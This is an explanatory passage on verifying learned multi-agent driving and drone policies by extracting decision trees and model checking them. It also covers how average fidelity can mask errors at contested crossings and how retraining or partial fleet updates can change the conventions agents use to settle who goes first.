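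Ringer and Tokic (2026) point out in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that extracted trees often remain too complex to understand. They remove parts of the tree step by step and rerun the policy after each change to check that it still performs well. Their tests used standard control problems and simulated robots, where no two agents have to settle who goes first. In traffic, a pruned tree that swapped "faster first" for "slower first" could score just as well among copies of itself, so the tester should also check that the order of passing stays the same.

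### Model checking small cases

Another advantage of a tree is that software can check it in every situation that could arise, a method called model checking. The software builds a model of all reachable states and tests whether a temporal-logic formula holds in them. If the formula fails, many model checkers can show a sequence of events that leads to the violation.

The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of road users. If each road user at a crossing has 40 possible positions and 5 possible speeds, it has 200 states. Two road users have 40,000 combined states, three have 8 million and five have 320 billion. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that guarantees become harder to provide as policies grow.

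Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, combined tree extraction with model checking for teams of simulated drones. The drones moved on a 20-by-20 grid, exchanged messages and tried to reach three targets. The trees matched the networks 78.2% of the time with only the drones' raw observations as inputs, and 97.9% of the time with 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest neighbour. Each tree still had about 1,800 questions, but people checking a specific danger could extract parts with 8 to 15 questions.

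For five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements. The probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3% (the limit was 1%), and the probability of a deadlock was 0.8% (the limit was 2%). The calculation took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven, when the model had 9.87 million states. To make this feasible, Farooq and Iqbal had to model the drones two at a time, estimate the behaviour of the rest from simulations, and add up the collision probabilities for all pairs.

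These results apply to the trees, and the networks could behave differently. With a 2.1% chance of a different action at each of 200 steps, the theoretical upper bound on the increase in collision probability is $200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%.

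Their calculation for seven drones does not guarantee a rate below 1%, although they state that the total would stay well below that limit. They allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each of the 21 pairs, and these errors could add up to 1.68 points, which is above the limit before counting any collisions. Such a large total is unlikely, and simulation of the networks gave 0.38%.

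High average fidelity can also hide errors where priority matters. If contested crossings make up 2% of a policy's decisions, a tree could get every one of them wrong and still match the network 98% of the time. Only 7% of the disagreements between Farooq and Iqbal's trees and networks occurred when drones were within two cells of each other. If the drones were that close at least 7% of the time, the trees matched the networks at least as well there as elsewhere. To check a priority convention, the tester should measure fidelity on contested encounters alone.

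### When the partners or the software change

Each of these checks shows how a policy behaves with particular partners. A robot that yields to every car from its own training run may do something else when a human driver hesitates. Model checking has the same limitation because its model includes assumptions about how the others behave. Farooq and Iqbal's guarantees also assume that the drones start at random positions, so the guarantees don't cover drones that start in a cluster. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports that driving policies succeeded less often when the other cars replayed recordings, and attributes this partly to the loss of the conventions used in training. A developer would need to repeat the contested encounters with people and, where possible, with other companies' vehicles.

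Retraining can invalidate the results even if the partners stay the same. The new policy has different weights, so an old tree no longer describes it, and a new run may settle on another order. Running every version on the same set of contested encounters would reveal many such changes if the set is large enough. If retraining reverses the order in 2% of contested encounters, a set of 63 independent encounters would show no reversal 28% of the time. With 200, this falls to less than 2%.

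A company also rarely updates all its vehicles at once. When half of a fleet has the new version, about half of the meetings within that fleet pair an old policy with a new one. Each version might work well with itself but clash with the other. The developer can test for this before release by treating the two versions as separate training runs in a cross-play matrix.
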